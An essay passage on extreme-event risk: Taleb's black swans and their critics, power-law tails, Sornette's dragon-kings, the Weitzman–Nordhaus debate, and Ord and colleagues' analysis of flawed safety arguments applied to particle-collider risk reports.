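Robert Lund discussed Taleb's story about Las Vegas, in which the six largest losses had nothing to do with gambling and one followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. Lund granted that no probability model was likely to include a kidnapping, but asked exactly what the model was meant to describe. A model of the roulette tables can leave out kidnappers without being faulty, but a manager would be wrong to treat it as a model of everything the casino could lose.

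In his response, Taleb said he criticized statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised its record in gambling theory, measurement error and thermodynamics, and in psychological experiments, where an outlier counts as a single observation and does little harm. His response is much milder than the book, which calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud".

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician, was less accommodating. His 2008 review held that ordinary probability can handle such cases. A standard extension of Laplace's rule shows how much can be said for this view. After *n* white swans and no others, the probability that the next *m* will all be white is

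$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With *n* and *m* both at 1,000, this is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly one half. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans should give about even odds that at least one of the next thousand will be another colour, and reasoning this way never makes anyone certain that all swans are white. By the same rule, the turkey should expect about an even chance of missing a meal at least once in its next thousand days.

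The calculation works because the list of outcomes included "not white" from the start, covering every other colour. For the turkey, the equivalent is "not fed", which covers both the farmer oversleeping and the farmer killing it. The rule gives the probability that the turkey won't be fed, but no way to tell how bad the outcome will be. Lindley's view is therefore right about the swan, but it leaves open the harder problem of outcomes whose consequences nobody has thought to list.

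Andrew Gelman, another Bayesian, usually agreed with Lindley about statistics but disagreed with him about *The Black Swan*. In *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan* (2009), he explained that Lindley had judged the book on its statistical content, whereas he himself liked it for its ideas and stories. He approved of Robert's suggestion that a black swan amounts to a "model shift". In Gelman's experience models are never true, so statisticians should look for important features of the data that a fitted model fails to capture, and use those failures to build a better model. This is sound practice, but it needs data that conflict with the model, and the turkey's data fitted its model perfectly for a thousand days.

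Robert also worried that a total mistrust of science would drive people towards charlatans with ready answers. Gelman guessed that Taleb might prefer citizens who think critically to those awed by their financial advisers.

### Aven's wider definition

Safety engineers wanted a definition they could use when reviewing an oil platform or a chemical plant. In 2013 Terje Aven built his three categories of extreme surprise on the idea that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. On an oil platform, an unknown unknown could be a chemical reaction that nobody has ever observed. Aven's "unknown known" could be a valve fault that another company has documented but the platform's own analysts have never heard of. The third category could include the simultaneous failure of two pumps, which the analysts had considered but dismissed as too unlikely to matter.

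The two-pump failure is the contentious case, since the analysts had thought of it. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association guide to which Aven was a key contributor, helps explain why it is included. The guide writes a probability as *P(A|K)*, the probability of event *A* given background knowledge *K*. In one example, past records might suggest two large leaks per hundred years of operating an installation. An analyst who knows that this installation has had many small leaks might raise the estimate to 5 in 100 for the coming year. That number also depends on assumptions, perhaps that crews will follow a certain procedure, but it doesn't show how safe those assumptions are. Someone could give a probability of 0.5 both to a coin landing heads and to a terrorist attack, with strong grounds for the first and almost none for the second. Analysts who judge an event's probability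 "negligible" may therefore know as little about it as if they had never considered it.

Aven's definition suits an industry that wants to act on black swans. The preface to the Norwegian guide ends with a call for companies to detect them in time, which would make no sense if a black swan had to be unimaginable. Other safety researchers objected in 2015 that the term should cover only unknown unknowns, because the wider usage encourages poor risk management. Their worry is understandable. After an accident, a company that had calculated the risk and dismissed it should examine the calculation, but it has less reason to do so if the accident gets the same label as one caused by a reaction unknown to science. Process-safety specialists have also disagreed about whether the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Macondo oil-well blowout were black swans, and some have changed their minds.

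### Grey swans and gray rhinos

Taleb called extreme events that people can partly foresee "gray swans". The third part of his book is titled "Those Gray Swans of Extremistan", and Extremistan is his word for the parts of life that fat-tailed distributions govern. Other writers use "grey swan" more loosely, for any extreme event that people know about but underrate, as the port's planners did with the storm surge.

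Neither term fits a danger that is both obvious and likely. The policy analyst Michele Wucker coined "gray rhino" for dangers of this kind that people ignore, and used it as the title of her 2016 book about them. The financial crisis of 2008, Hurricane Katrina and Hurricane Sandy are candidates. GARP's *Swans, rhinos and elephants are animating risk debates*, from an association of risk managers, points out that risk assessments and warnings had preceded all three, and that people had largely ignored them.

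| Term | Had people thought of the event? | How likely did they think it was? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black swan, in the strict sense | No | They had no estimate | They did not imagine it |
| Grey swan | Yes | Very unlikely | They did not plan for it |
| Gray rhino | Yes | Likely | They did not act |

The same event can fall into different categories for different people. The 2008 crisis was a gray rhino for analysts who had been warning about mortgages, a grey swan for a bank that had considered a national fall in house prices and dismissed it, and a black swan for a saver who had never thought that a bank could fail. Some of the confusion over these terms probably comes from classifying events without saying whose knowledge is meant. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans and related concepts*, observed that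 the relationship between the terms was still unclear despite considerable research.

The choice of term also affects who gets the blame. *Moving beyond black swan excuse*, an editorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), reports the complaint of Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering, that officials and companies call disasters black swans to excuse poor planning. She reserves the term for events that people could not have imagined because they had known nothing like them. She calls a disaster in which several forces combine a "perfect storm". Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, similarly write that many so-called black swans seem, in hindsight, to have been foreseeable.

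Fischhoff's findings suggest that hindsight is a poor guide to whether a disaster was a black swan. His students overestimated what others could have known, even when they were trying not to, and he thought it unfair to castigate people for occasional surprises when their information had been limited. Documents written before the disaster are better evidence than anyone's memory of what seemed likely. A dated warning proves that somebody had imagined the danger, so for that person at least it was no black swan. To show that the people in charge should have listened, an investigator would also need to know how many equally confident warnings they received at the time turned out to be false alarms.

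## 2007 to 2012: The mathematics of extreme events

Taleb's claim that a few extreme events shape most of history is plausible only if the effects of historical events are distributed more like wealth than like height. If the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, joins a thousand adults who average 1.7 metres, the group's combined height rises by 0.16 per cent. If someone with 50 billion dollars joins a thousand adults who own 100,000 dollars each, the group's combined wealth rises about five-hundredfold. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) makes the same comparison with Bill Gates and puts the increase at more than 100,000 times. That is an exaggeration, since it would require the others to own only about 500 dollars each.

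Height has a thin-tailed distribution, in which extremes are too rare and mild to affect the total much, whereas wealth has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a single extreme value can exceed all the others combined.

The usual model of a thin tail is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations. About two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation. The usual model of a fat tail is a power law:

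$$P(X > k) = k^{-a}$$

Here *k* is the size of an event as a multiple of the smallest event counted, and *a* is the tail exponent. If the smallest flood counted costs $1 million and *a* is 2, then one flood in 100 costs more than $10 million and one in 10,000 costs more than $100 million. A lower exponent means a fatter tail.

The two models differ most in how much the probability of exceeding a threshold falls when the threshold doubles. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than 5 standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of more than 10 is about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>, so this doubling divides the probability by more than 10<sup>16</sup>. Under a power law with *a* = 2, doubling the threshold divides the probability by 4, whether from 5 to 10 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

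Fat-tailed events have no typical large size. A normally distributed value that exceeds 6 standard deviations will on average be only slightly above 6. Under a power law with tail exponent *a*, the average event above a threshold is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the threshold, or twice the threshold when *a* is 2. In Taleb's example, if a war is certain to kill more than 5 million people, one should expect it to kill 10 million or more. Someone can therefore correctly predict that an event will happen and still be ruined by its size. The bank Morgan Stanley foresaw a credit crisis before 2008 but misjudged its extent and needed a rescue.

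### Estimating the exponent

Anyone who knew the exponent could calculate the chance of an event far larger than any on record. But a small error in the exponent causes a large error in the calculated chance. For an event 1,000 times the smallest, an exponent of 1.5 gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and an exponent of 2 gives 1 in a million.

The standard estimate of *a* is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of the events' sizes. Its standard error is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of events. With thirty events and an estimate of 2, the true exponent could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7. The chance of the thousandfold event would then be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 126 million. Four hundred events would narrow the range of exponents to about 1.8 to 2.2, but the highest and lowest probabilities would still differ by a factor of about 15. These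 figures assume that the tail follows a power law.

In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) reports more than 40,000 estimates of the power-law exponent from different samples of economic data. The average error was more than 1, and a smaller change in the exponent was enough to multiply the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten. Taleb uses power laws because changing the exponent shows how much a calculation depends on rare events, but he doesn't insist that markets obey them.

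### Infinite averages

When the exponent *a* is 1 or less, the average size of an event is infinite. We can group events by size to see why: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. When *a* is 1, each group is half as common as the one before, but its events are twice as large, so every group adds the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many groups, so the average has no limit. When *a* is below 1, each group adds more than the last.

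The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite when *a* is 2 or less. As *a* falls, the variance becomes infinite before the mean does, because squaring gives large events more weight. Much of ordinary statistics, including the standard deviation and most regression, relies on a finite variance.

Any real set of records has a finite average and variance, even when the underlying distribution does not. In that case, the recorded average looks steady for years and then jumps when a giant event occurs. If losses from house fires had an infinite average, no premium would cover the insurer's expected losses.

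Taleb looked for this kind of instability in 43 financial series, each with 16 to 56 years of daily prices. He measured kurtosis, which averages the fourth power of each day's deviation, so a move ten times larger than another counts 10,000 times as much. If 10,000 daily moves followed a normal distribution, the largest should supply about 0.6 per cent of the total. Taleb found that one day in 46 years supplied 94 per cent of the total for silver, and one day in 56 years supplied 79 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

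Silver and the S&P 500 are among his most extreme cases. The median share in his table is 12 per cent, wheat's is 2 per cent, and only seven of the 43 series exceed half. His essay in *Edge* also listed sugar and the dollar–yen rate among markets where one day supplied 70 to 90 per cent, but the table gives 30 per cent for sugar and 27 per cent for dollar–yen. Even 12 per cent is twenty times the share expected under a normal distribution, so these markets have fat tails, but the claim that a single day outweighs decades of data is true of only some of them.

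### The fourth quadrant

Fat tails do not harm everyone who faces them. Someone who bets a friend ten dollars that war will break out doesn't lose more if the war turns out to be enormous. Taleb therefore sorts decisions by what the decision-maker stands to lose as well as by the type of tail:

| | The payoff depends only on whether the event happens | The payoff depends on the event's size |
|---|---|---|
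| **Thin tails** | Forecasting is safe (a casino bet) | Statistical methods mostly work (insuring many houses that burn independently) |
| **Fat tails** | Errors do little harm (a small bet on whether a war starts) | The fourth quadrant: models are dangerous (a bank that has borrowed heavily to invest) |

For the fourth quadrant, Taleb mostly warns against trying to predict the payoff from remote events, treating a calm record as evidence of safety, and relying on standard deviations or measures such as value-at-risk. A bank may calculate correctly that it has a 99 per cent chance of losing no more than 1 million dollars, but in the remaining 1 per cent of cases it could lose 10 million or 100 million. He also distrusts stress tests based on past crises, because in his data extreme losses in one year did not help to predict extreme losses in the next.

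Taleb also advises against cutting spare capacity to improve efficiency. On one day in August 2007, the bank Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its usual volume of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. He compares spare capacity to a second kidney, which takes resources to maintain and is occasionally essential.

The main remedy is to leave the fourth quadrant by limiting the possible loss, since no one can control the distribution. An investor who keeps 90 per cent of her money in short-term government debt and puts the rest into risky ventures can lose only about 10 per cent, however badly the ventures go, so she does not need to know the tail exponent.

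This is good advice for an investor, but it often moves the danger elsewhere. If she limits her loss by buying insurance, the insurer takes on the risk of the extreme loss. Taleb concedes in a footnote that an insurer with many capped claims can face a total so large that the caps hardly matter. A country also can't buy insurance that would cap its deaths in a war.

### Deaths in war

Wars seem to have far fatter tails than markets. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2009) reproduces an earlier author's power-law fit to a table of wars by intensity, with an exponent of about 0.4. He gives an exponent of about 3 for the Dow Jones share index. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.4 means that the average war is infinitely large, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

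Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way round this using records of the past 2,000 years. They converted death tolls to a scale that leaves ordinary wars almost unchanged but has no upper limit, fitted the tail on that scale, and converted back to get a finite average. Because historians disagree widely about old death tolls, Cirillo and Taleb also generated 100,000 versions of the data, with each toll somewhere between its low and high estimates, and estimated the exponent for each version from the hundred or so largest conflicts (Taleb, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020). The results hardly differed from the estimate based on all the data.

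Their main finding is that the true average is considerably higher than the average of the wars on record, as one should expect with a fat tail. Suppose the exponent is 1.2, which is high enough for the average to be finite. Only about one event in 4,000 is more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest, but those events account for a quarter of the true average. A record of 500 events will probably include none of them, in which case its average will be about a quarter too low.

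Cirillo and Taleb also examined the gaps between large wars and found no trend, which they presented as evidence against the "long peace", the claim that violence has been declining. The gaps do show that a quiet period proves little, as with the port's sixty years of tide readings. But several quiet decades are compatible with either view, so it is also hard to rule out a decline. Cirillo and Taleb's statement that no trend "can be asserted" is well supported, whereas the book goes further and states that the risk has not been decreasing.

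### Sornette's dragon-kings

Under a single power law, large events are small events that kept growing. A great earthquake begins like any other, so its beginning has no special feature to detect. Sornette thinks this is wrong for many of the extremes that matter most, which he calls dragon-kings. They are "kings" because some royal fortunes are too large to fit the distribution of their subjects' wealth, and "dragons" because they are a different kind of animal. *Prediction* (2010), a book chapter that Sornette co-wrote, presents them as a direct refutation of the black swan view.

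One of Sornette's examples is Paris. The sizes of other French cities closely follow a power law, but Paris is several times larger than the law predicts. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralized government, which made the capital attract still more people and power. Another example is the failure of composite materials in the laboratory. Under constant stress, tiny cracks in the material give off sounds whose energies follow a power law. Then one crack grows faster and faster until the material breaks, releasing many times more energy than any earlier crack. In both cases the mechanism is positive feedback, in which growth causes more growth.

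His financial example shows how people can miss such an event by looking only at single days' losses. The Nasdaq, an American share index, falls 10 per cent in one day about once every four years, or on about one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three such falls in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in 4 million years. Yet crashes of that size have occurred repeatedly within a few decades, because one day's losses lead to the next day's during a crash. Sornette therefore measures the whole unbroken run of losses, and finds that the largest runs lie off the curve that fits the rest.

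The warning signs are supposed to come from the approach to a tipping point. In a bubble, buyers imitate one another and borrow to buy more, so prices rise at an accelerating rate that cannot last. Sornette's method fits the price *p* to a curve that depends on *x*, the time left until a critical date when the bubble is most likely to end. His former co-author Anders Johansen, in *Comment on recent claims by Sornette and Zhou*, sets out the formula, which simplifies to

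$$p \approx A + x^{z}\,[B + C\cos(\omega \ln x + \phi)].$$

The term with *B* describes the acceleration, and the cosine adds swings that become shorter as the critical date approaches. If *ω* is 9, each swing lasts about half as long as the one before. An analyst fits the curve to past prices to estimate the critical date.

Sornette claims in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. *Dragon-kings* (2012), a review of the subject, cites a paper he and his colleagues posted in June 2008 that diagnosed an oil bubble the month before the price peaked.

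A list of successful forecasts means little without the failures, so Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) sealed their forecasts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. In November and December 2009 they identified four bubbles but published only a digital fingerprint of each document, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word. They revealed the names on 3 May 2010. In the second instalment, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), they commit to reporting every case and set out to test whether they can date the end of a bubble better than chance. This design is much better than looking back for successes, but it still requires a careful estimate of how often forecasts would succeed by chance, because volatile prices often turn within any window of a few months.

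Other researchers have found the method fragile. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), which applied it to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, points out that the curve has seven adjustable parameters and the data are very noisy. The predicted date depends on which stretch of prices the analyst fits, and sometimes the pattern precedes a gentle decline or even a rise. Of two predictions published in advance, one was right and one was wrong. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) notes that leaving out a few data points can change the result from bubble to no bubble. *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models* (2021) found that the error in the predicted date fell only slightly as the event approached, and not by a statistically significant amount, though one would expect a genuine warning to become more accurate.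 Johansen himself published his comment because press releases were citing his work to support a forecast for the S&P 500 that Sornette and a colleague had made without him.

The case that dragon-kings are outliers is therefore stronger than the case that they can be predicted. Paris is plainly too big for the curve, but knowing that does not help anyone forecast the next such outlier. Engineers can learn the warning sounds of a breaking material because they can break hundreds of samples, whereas economists have only a few great crashes to learn from. Identifying outliers also requires some caution. Sornette says no single method identifies them and researchers need a range of tools, but the more measures someone tries, the more likely one is to produce an outlier by chance.

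Sornette also refutes Taleb less directly than he suggests. He uses "black swan" for any very large event from a power law, which is closer to what Taleb called a grey swan. A bubble that gives readable warnings would not be a black swan in Taleb's strict sense to anyone who had read them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more radical conclusion about fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

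It starts from how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have become poor. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's set at 1. Economists often assume that the value of a little more consumption is

$$C^{-\eta},$$

where *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, a plausible value according to Weitzman, a society reduced to a tenth of today's consumption would value an extra dollar 100 times as much as people do now. At a hundredth, it would value the dollar 10,000 times as much.

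Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation. People have to estimate the standard deviation from a finite number of observations, so they should average over all the values it might have. Some of those values are large, and including them turns the thin normal tail into a fat one. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it normal again.

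The expected value of a future dollar is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the value of a dollar in that outcome. As outcomes get worse, the probability shrinks as a power law while the value grows exponentially. With a tail exponent of 10, which makes the tail thin by the standards of markets or wars, doubling the fall in the logarithm of consumption from 20 to 40 divides the probability by about 1,000 and multiplies the value of a dollar by more than 10<sup>17</sup>. The sum is infinite, so society should apparently give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst future.

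Weitzman did not think the infinity should be taken literally, so he put a floor under consumption and linked it to the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Valuing a life at 100 years' consumption puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's level, while valuing civilization ten times as highly puts it at 0.1 per cent. The floor makes the expected value finite, but that value depends heavily on where the floor is, and nobody knows how to set it. The theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, however much data people have.

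He illustrated the danger with estimates of a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He got these figures by combining 22 studies and adding an allowance for gases that warming might release, such as methane from thawing permafrost. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

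William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in 2009 that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, which objects first to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost 10 trillion dollars, then on Weitzman's assumption society should pay even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. In practice, people accept a tiny risk of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

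The theorem also does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on what to do, even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite. Nordhaus also thought the climate figures were too high. He used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a firm upper limit on warming would rule out the infinite result.

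Nordhaus then estimated how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.3 for the thirty largest in a related sample. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the expected value of a dollar would be infinite only if *η* were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

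That threshold seems too high by one. His exponents describe the chance that consumption falls below a given level, and for a tail of that kind the average of *C*<sup>−*η*</sup> becomes infinite as soon as *η* reaches the exponent. His conclusion still holds if *η* is 2, because all his estimates of the exponent are above 2. But the estimate for the thirty largest disasters exceeds 2 by less than its standard error of 0.43, so the data give little reason for confidence. The data also come from single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world, which would not be true in a global collapse.

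In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already conceded that Nordhaus had a valid point about how to combine the climate studies, but replied that even a 2 per cent chance of extreme warming was disturbing. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's climate model used the same formula for the value of consumption that Nordhaus criticized. That model estimated the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve that economists had fitted to mild warming. Other curves that fitted equally well led to much stricter limits on emissions.

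Nordhaus is more convincing about the infinity, which depends on assumptions that few people would accept on reflection. But Weitzman is right that removing it does not produce a reliable number. Nordhaus wrote that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but he agreed that analysts should check whether their answers keep changing as they include rarer events.

### Larger events and new kinds of event

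All these calculations begin with a choice of what to measure, such as deaths in a war, the fall in a share index or degrees of warming. The tail exponent gives the chance of a larger value of that quantity. The port's planners could fit a power law to their sixty years of tide readings and allow for a storm surge much higher than any on record. This would help, and a higher wall might even hold back a small tsunami. But they couldn't use the fit to estimate how often the Cascadia subduction zone ruptures.

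Taleb responds to this by assuming fat tails when he knows little about the distribution. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not give a value for the tail exponent. Nordhaus ends with a list of other possible tail events, including earthquakes, asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Scientists can use counts of small earthquakes and asteroids to estimate how often larger ones occur, but they have no comparable records for robotic enslavement.

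## 2008 to 2010: The chance that a risk estimate is itself wrong

When there are no past cases to count, experts can sometimes calculate a risk from theory instead. Physicists did this when people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. These calculations can put a risk as low as one in a billion, but the chance that the experts have made a mistake may be far larger. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how this possibility should change the estimate. All three researchers were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

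### The formula

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument for safety is sound. Since the argument is either sound or flawed, the probability of *X* is the probability of a catastrophe with a sound argument plus the probability of a catastrophe with a flawed one:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

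$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Experts who write a safety report estimate only *P(X|A)*, the probability of a catastrophe given that their own argument is sound.

Suppose they calculate a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

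or about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

More precise calculation would hardly help. If the experts cut their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total risk would fall by only 0.1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total. Even if the experts proved the catastrophe impossible, the reader would still put the risk at one in a million, because the proof might be wrong too.

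For most risks, this correction is too small to matter. An extra one-in-a-million chance is not worth investigating when the risk is a house fire, but it is worth some effort when a billion people could die.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues began their estimate of the chance of a flaw with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many serious errors never lead to a retraction, though they concede that the hard sciences may be more reliable than medicine.

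"Probing the Improbable" divides model error into faults in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a faulty theory. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the way heat flows through rock, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a faulty model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a faulty calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

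The argument is sound only if the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for these conditions, and mistakes in calculation don't depend on the theory or model, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M|T)\,P(C).$$

Suppose the theory behind a risk estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The argument as a whole then has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of error in a single simple calculation, because hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

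### How far experts trust their own numbers

Studies of measurement show more directly how well scientists judge their own errors. A physicist who measures a constant of nature, such as the speed of light, also reports how far off the value might be. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values with later, better ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. They noted that psychologists had found the same overconfidence in laboratory studies.

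Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed and scientists estimated their size correctly, two results would differ by more than five times that uncertainty in about 1 comparison in 1.7 million. Differences that large occurred in 7.8 per cent of comparisons (1 in 13) for seven fundamental constants, 2.4 per cent in particle physics and 2 per cent in medicine.

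These errors have a fat-tailed distribution. Bailey's fit for the constants gives a tail exponent of about 1.8, low enough to make the variance infinite. The exponent rises to about 3.2 without Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. When six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, the exponent was about 10, so their errors were much closer to a normal distribution. Good practice can evidently make large errors rarer.

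One of Bailey's examples shows why such errors are hard to allow for. For five years, physicists at the LEP collider near Geneva did not know that local trains were affecting their measurements of a particle's mass. Current was leaking from the railway line and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe. The physicists had not thought of trains, so their stated uncertainty did not include this effect.

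The best-known laboratory evidence comes from Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. They asked Harvard students to estimate unfamiliar quantities by giving a range for each. A student might give a low figure with only a 1 per cent chance that the truth was lower, and a high figure with only a 1 per cent chance that it was higher. The truth should then fall outside the range 2 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, collected the results of this and later studies:

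| Who gave the ranges | How often the truth should have fallen outside | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard business students | 2% | 46% |
| Another group of them, asked for wider ranges | 0.2% | 40% |
| Later groups, before training | 2% | 39% |
| The same later groups, after training | 2% | 23% |
| Weather forecasters, predicting the next day's high temperature | 25% | 27% and 21% in two studies |

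The training consisted of showing the students their results and urging them to spread out their extreme values. The forecasters may have done better because they had given probabilities daily for years and soon found out whether each forecast was right. But experience did not always help. In another study, forecasters' ranges should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time but missed it 30 per cent of the time.

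An obvious remedy is to widen every range, but it is hard to know by how much. Alpert and Raiffa also asked for ranges that should have contained the truth half the time, and these contained it only a third of the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests widening such ranges by about half, which works if the errors follow a normal distribution. The shape of the tail matters much more for more extreme ranges. The students' 98 per cent ranges contained the truth only 54 per cent of the time. To correct this, they would have to be about three times as wide under a normal distribution, but 28 times as wide under a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail exponent of 1.

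Lichtenstein and colleagues saw that this could affect estimates of catastrophic risk. A $3 million American study of nuclear safety had used ranges for failure rates at each level of its analysis. If every range was too narrow, the errors would compound instead of cancelling out.

This evidence shows that an expert's sincere confidence is a poor reason to dismiss the possibility of error, but it does not measure how likely a particular safety argument is to be flawed. The students were guessing at facts they could not check, and a wrong value for a constant does not usually turn something safe into something dangerous.

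### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. People had suggested that such a machine might destroy the Earth by making a black hole, by causing empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state, or by producing a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

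The usual reply is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Moon and other bodies, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. The comparison is imperfect because colliders smash particles together head-on and can leave slow debris. When a cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest, the debris flies off at great speed and has little chance to interact.

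In a 1999 paper that became an important part of the case for RHIC's safety, Dar, De Rujula and a colleague dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up in new stars and destroy them. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, Dar and his colleagues concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to rule out.

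RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in treating the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that it was safe. Even if planets were regularly destroyed, anyone still alive would be on a surviving planet and would see an intact Earth and Moon. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, partly by using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

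Ord and colleagues rightly present this as proof that experts can miss an important flaw in a safety argument. But the corrected limit was lower than the original one, and the collider was apparently safe despite the flaw.

### Several arguments at once

Most of the worry about the LHC was about black holes, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments against this danger. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if tiny black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones on Earth, unless they could quickly lose their electric charge. A black hole that cannot evaporate probably cannot lose its charge quickly either. Third, if stable, neutral black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers see very old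 stars of both kinds.

Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the ways the others could fail. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all three arguments, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10,000. The arguments about evaporation and electric charge both rely on current theories of black holes, so an error in those theories could defeat both. The argument from old stars relies more on observation, so it adds more protection.

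Scientists may also share a bias. Bailey found that physicists' measurements agree more closely when published around the same time, which suggests that expectations or common methods influence them. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Some writers on AI risk picture several layers of protection against disaster. Grossi (2025) similarly argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between these layers can make disaster more probable than it first appears.

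For this reason, Ord and colleagues recommend asking other people to repeat the calculations, looking for different theories that lead to the same answer, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

### If the argument fails, how likely is disaster?

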